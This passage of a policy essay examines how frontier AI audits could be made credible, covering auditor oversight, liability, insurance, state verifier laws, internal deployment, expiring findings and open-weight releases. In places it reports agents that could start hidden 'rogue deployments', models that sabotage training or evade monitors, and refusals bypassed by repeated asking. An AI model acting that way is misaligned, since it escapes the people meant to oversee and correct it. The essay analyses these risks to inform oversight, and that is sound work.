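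A supervisor with the power to inspect finished audits would make false reports more likely to be exposed. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, a nonprofit that sets standards, inspects audits and punishes auditors for bad ones. For AI, such a body could have a second team repeat part of an audit with the same access. If it rechecked one audit in five and caught 80% of the false reports it looked at, the chance of exposure would be 16%. In the earlier example, where exposure would lose the auditor $30 million, the expected loss from a false report would be $4.8 million, still less than the $6 million at stake. The supervisor would need to recheck more than a quarter of the audits, impose larger penalties, or work alongside rules that reduce how much an auditor loses by writing a harsh report.

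The PCAOB's own record is mixed. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits, so the figure for all audits may be lower, but 46% is still a poor result two decades after the reform. The high figure may also mean that inspectors are good at finding faults. Brundage and colleagues add that inspectors have repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who mechanically follow checklists and could miss larger problems.

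Supervisors need protection from the firms they supervise. KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential information about which of its audits inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then revised their work on some of those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A supervisor for AI would need to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect and make its staff wait before they can work for a firm they supervised.

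### Lawsuits and insurance

If victims could sue auditors for careless reports, auditors would have more to lose. But auditors have far less money than developers, so damages would soon reach the limit of what they can pay. Greater liability may also leave the most dangerous models unexamined, because a sensible small auditor would turn them down.

Developers could also sue their auditors. An honest report might lower a company's share price, and the company could afford a much longer court case than the auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable. Making the lead auditor sign the findings personally may be a cheaper improvement. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this has improved financial audits.

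Insurers are good candidates to pay auditors because they lose money if a reassuring report is wrong. An insurer that covers a hospital's AI system could require an audit, charge less for safer systems, and drop auditors whose reports prove unreliable. Governments could create similar demand by buying only audited AI for health care and defense.

An insurer, however, has no financial reason to care about damage beyond its policy limit. Under a $100 million policy, it would pay the same amount whether a biological attack did $1 billion or $1 trillion in damage. It also has no past catastrophes of this kind to base its prices on. Some insurers have begun excluding AI-related harms from their policies, so they have no reason to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the ordinary risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.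 Insurers are therefore unlikely to be enough for the biological-weapons claim.

### State-licensed private verifiers

Several American states are trying to combine private expertise with public approval. California's governor signed two such bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813 directs the state to qualify and designate independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Virginia ordered a study of a similar system in April, according to Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes such systems and sponsored SB 813.

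Illinois went further with a law, signed on July 6, that will require large frontier developers to retain independent auditors to assess their compliance. It is the first such requirement in an American state, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect later. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports that the bill passed the state's House 110 to 0 with AI companies' support. The companies may have supported it because they welcome scrutiny, or because they expect it to cause them little trouble.

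A compulsory audit makes it harder for a careless company to avoid scrutiny, but an auditor paid by that company still has a conflict of interest. This was true in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory. If developers can choose among licensed verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be the easiest to satisfy. Developers would have even more reason to look for a lenient one if a certificate protected them from lawsuits, as an early version of SB 813 proposed.

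Europe has long used private bodies to approve risky products. One of them, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality controls of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone until 2010. TÜV announced its inspections in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence. European rules now require surprise visits to makers of medical devices. A state that licenses AI verifiers would need to check their work in a similar way and be willing to revoke licenses.

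### Government testers or private auditors?

The case for private auditors rests mainly on skill and speed. Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a private firm can change its tests without waiting for a new regulation. Several private auditors can also try different methods, whereas a flaw in a single agency's method would affect every test. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors under public oversight, partly because of the FAA's difficulties with Boeing. Some of them work for organizations, such as AIUC, that would benefit from more private auditing, but their point about salaries is hard to dispute.

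The American government's testing center, CAISI (now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Britain shows that a government can do better. As of January, its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, making it considerably larger than METR or Apollo Research.

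Supporters of state testing point out that a government can compel a company to cooperate, as the European Commission now can, and can keep a dangerous model off the market. A government also doesn't depend on developers for fees, and citizens can vote it out if it tolerates too much risk, whereas they have no say over a private auditor. That matters because how much risk of a biological attack to accept is a political as well as a technical judgement.

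Critics of both approaches worry about capture, in which a checker starts to serve the interests it is supposed to restrain. Private auditors can become too friendly with their clients. A government may want its country's companies to win the AI race, may use their models in its military, or may punish a company it dislikes. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American testing center had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. That doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result, but it gives outsiders more reason to wonder whether someone did.

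In the Wirecard scandal, private and public checkers both failed. A private panel that examined company accounts for the German state spent more than a year on Wirecard's without reaching a result. The financial regulator, BaFin, temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported suspicions about the company. Afterwards, Germany gave the panel's work to BaFin. This ended the divided responsibility but gave more power to an agency that had badly misjudged the case.

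A government is better placed than private specialists to require the audit, guarantee access and assign the auditor, because these tasks need legal authority more than rare technical skill. The specialists can do most of the testing. Government scientists could then repeat a sample of it, and would be the natural choice for tests that need classified knowledge about weapons. To reduce political control over the supervisor, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. This would protect it from any one government, but rival governments might struggle to agree on appointments.

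Any of these arrangements would need more auditors than exist. Miles Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. If each of the accord's six signatories needed a permanent team of 20, those teams would take 120 of these people before anyone checked the auditors' work or examined a Chinese model. Many of the most qualified people have also worked for a developer. Brundage, the lead author of the auditing proposal, and his co-author Steven Adler both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know where a company might hide a problem, but they may also have friends there.

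Strict independence rules would shrink this group further, so the supply of auditors has to grow at the same time. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, who often have the technical skills and no stake in a developer, and pairing large accounting firms with small groups of AI specialists. Steady demand helped other industries develop enough testers. The safety mark of UL, an American product-testing organization, now appears on 22 billion products a year, but UL and similar bodies took many decades to develop their standards.

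## Is the moment of release the right time to check?

Safety checks can come too late no matter how many auditors there are. Most of the laws and tests described so far concern the weeks before a model's public release, but the danger can begin before customers get access. By then, the developer's staff may have used the model for months. The company may also change the product a week after release, and if it publishes the weights, nobody can take them back.

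### What can go wrong inside the company

In some ways a model is more dangerous inside the company than in a customer's hands. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use helpful-only versions internally. Companies may also let a model read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, which would give a model prone to sabotage far more opportunity than it would have in a customer's chat window.

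In early 2026 METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. That conclusion does not show that any agent did so, or that it could have kept going for long.

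A model's weights are also worth stealing before its release. In early April, when only a limited set of partners could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic already considered the model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Testing and training carry risks too. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, and Anthropic afterwards paused its higher-risk training exercises for unreleased models for several weeks.

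Some employees worry about models that customers may never see. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who think AI's power is outgrowing human control dangerously fast. If a company decides not to release such a model, the release check has worked, but employees may keep using the model every day. They may even use it to build the next model, which the public will get.

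### Which rules cover internal use?

California and New York address internal use most directly. Kwon and Casper explain that both states' laws require a large developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also review its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, and send officials a confidential summary every three months. Neither law defines "extensively" or gives officials a way to verify the summaries.

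The EU AI Act is less clear, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats its application to internal use as an open question. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper think would include most internal deployments. But the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. Until then, the AI Office would mostly have the company's general framework and any reports of serious incidents.

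Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in Congress has a similar gap. It defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying a model without complying wouldn't stop a company from using that model itself.

Officials also can't ask about a model they don't know exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report, among other things, how long agents work without human direction, what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted outsiders would get the sensitive details. That division seems sensible, because publishing a full description of the monitoring could help a misaligned model evade it.

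### A check before employees get the model

Developers already do some checking before internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different measures for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale for public release. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behavior, so a day is probably too short.

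*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes a longer check. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which would start a waiting period, initially 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. During that period, employees could use that version only for safety testing. The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could approve one named version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

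The company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang argues that blocking training too would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The fingerprint would show whether the company had tested the same weights it later used, but an auditor would still need a way to detect secret use during the wait.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed something similar. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. If a company finished a better model every two months and had to wait two months each time, its researchers would always be working with the previous model. This lag is part of the proposal's appeal to supporters of slower AI development.

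Patel would also require a model to be public for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, wants companies to do their research only with released models. Both proposals would let many more people look for faults, and METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 after weeks of public use.

A model can be safe enough for a company's own staff to use but too dangerous to release to the public. One that could teach a novice to make a pathogen is a fairly small risk among a few hundred vetted researchers and a large one among millions of strangers. A model that tampers with its successor's training may be more dangerous inside the company than among the public. If companies could use a model internally only if they also released it, they might be tempted to launch it before its filters were ready.

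### Conclusions that expire

New tools, rewritten instructions, relaxed filters or further training can invalidate even a careful finding within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to time each check according to how quickly the thing it examines changes.

| Kind of check | What it suits | Example for the biological-weapons claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | Management, safety culture and other things that change slowly | Once a year, auditors ask staff whether they felt free to object to a release | A problem may last for months before the next visit |
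| Event-triggered | New releases and serious incidents | A new search tool leads to another round of virology tests | Someone has to decide which events count |
| Continuous | Settings and behavior that can change daily | Software sends the same test requests every hour and alerts the auditor if more get through | It can miss anything its designers didn't think to measure |

If the only checks were yearly visits, a fault that appeared on a random day would go unexamined for six months on average. Hourly tests would find some faults almost immediately, but they can't detect that managers have started ignoring warnings.

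Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically if any condition fails. An auditor might conclude that "the filters stop nearly all dangerous biology requests, provided that the company doesn't weaken them, add tools or train the model further." If the company then added a tool, the finding would lapse until someone tested the new combination. The company wouldn't necessarily have to withdraw the product, but it could no longer claim that an auditor had approved the current version.

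It is hard to decide how much change should cancel a finding. If every small edit did, customers would soon ignore the cancellations. But if the company decides which changes matter, it can dismiss each one as minor. Kwon and Casper see this weakness in the European Code and in both state laws. The Code requires an updated report when a developer has reason to think its safety argument has been "materially undermined", for instance by new tools, but the developer makes that judgement.

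Small changes to a product can add up to a large loss of safety. Suppose a company changes its product every week, and each change makes jailbreaks 5% more likely to succeed than the week before. After 12 weeks, they would succeed about 80% more often (1.05<sup>12</sup> ≈ 1.8), although no single change looked important. Auditors should therefore compare the product with the last version they fully tested, rather than with last week's.

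### After the weights are public

All of this assumes the developer still controls the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on a private computer, so the check before publication is the last one that can keep the model from people who would misuse it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

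Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to the developer, and the developer can't suddenly change or retire the hospital's copy. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, is possible only with the weights.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows what a developer can do before giving up control. As Moonshot trained the model for longer, it kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model had practiced on. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

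Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks. The release version solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

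The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it canceled only about a sixth of the model's gain over K3. Still, few developers publish this kind of comparison, which suggests how much hacking ability comes with general programming skill. The effect of removing material may also last longer than that of training a model to refuse, because an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it to undo the removal. AISI had little trouble with refusals in the open models it tested in July. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

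Moonshot published the weights on November 4. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Moonshot said closed models that had been public for at least three months were still better at hacking than the new Kimi model.

An outside test is consistent with that. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and that neither completed the hardest one. In June, Anthropic had given Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards, only to selected partners. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

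Moonshot's principle therefore offers limited protection. It compares an open model with the best closed ones, so the level of hacking ability it permits rises whenever the closed models improve. A slightly weaker model that nobody can monitor may also be more dangerous than a stronger one whose developer can close an attacker's account.

A better check would test how dangerous someone could make the model by modifying its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A government could also set a fixed limit. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, AsiaOne reports, but it is unclear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

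### Why keep the release gate?

Kwon and Casper note that a check before deployment works well when deployment is a distinct event, because officials then know when the developer's duties apply. A public launch has a date, but internal use can grow gradually, from a few experiments to a tool the whole company depends on, without anyone deciding to deploy the model.

Outsiders also have the most influence just before a launch, because the company wants to start earning money from the model. After launch, customers build products on the model, so withdrawing it hurts them too. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off every customer. SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, came early enough for OpenAI to respond before launch.

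Release may also increase the number of people who could misuse a model from hundreds to millions. That probably makes it the most important single moment to check claims about whether novices could use the model to make biological weapons. Checks on the risk of sabotage or stolen weights have to come earlier.

### What a delay costs

Waiting longer to release a model gives testers more time, but it can hurt people who need the model for defense. In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. During that gap, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

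If closed developers had to wait 45 days, as Warner's bill proposes, and open developers did not, defenders who also had to wait would lose more than a third of a four-month head start, or about a fifth of a seven-month one. Most other users would lose less, since using the previous coding assistant for six more weeks rarely does serious harm.

The loss to defenders might be smaller too if open developers learn from closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, delaying a closed model's public release could also delay models trained on its outputs.

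Developers can avoid much of this by giving users access in stages, each of which needs a different check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, restricted access and hosting a model on the developer's own computers among the options. Anthropic's split between Mythos and Fable is one example.

| Stage | What to check first | What the developer can do if it goes wrong |
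|---|---|---|
| Testing and risky training | Whether the sandbox is sealed | Stop the run |
| Wide internal use | Signs of sabotage, the monitoring, and the security of the weights | Cut off access and inspect everything the model has changed |
| Selected partners | The partners' identity, purpose and security | Close their accounts |
| Public access through the developer | Whether the filters withstand determined attackers | Repair the filters or withdraw the model |
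| Published weights | What the most dangerous modified version could do | Warn people, but not recall the model |

Staged access also has problems. The developer usually chooses the partners and may favor large customers, leaving a small water company with old software to wait. Each additional partner is another place where an attacker could steal a password. As with the June executive order, early access helps much more against hacking than against biological weapons.

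Developers of open models can also release in stages, as long as they publish the weights last. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service from October 23, which gave outsiders 12 days to test it before the weights became public. AISI's results appeared 34 days after the weights did. If Moonshot had held the weights back until then, customers could still have used the model through its service.
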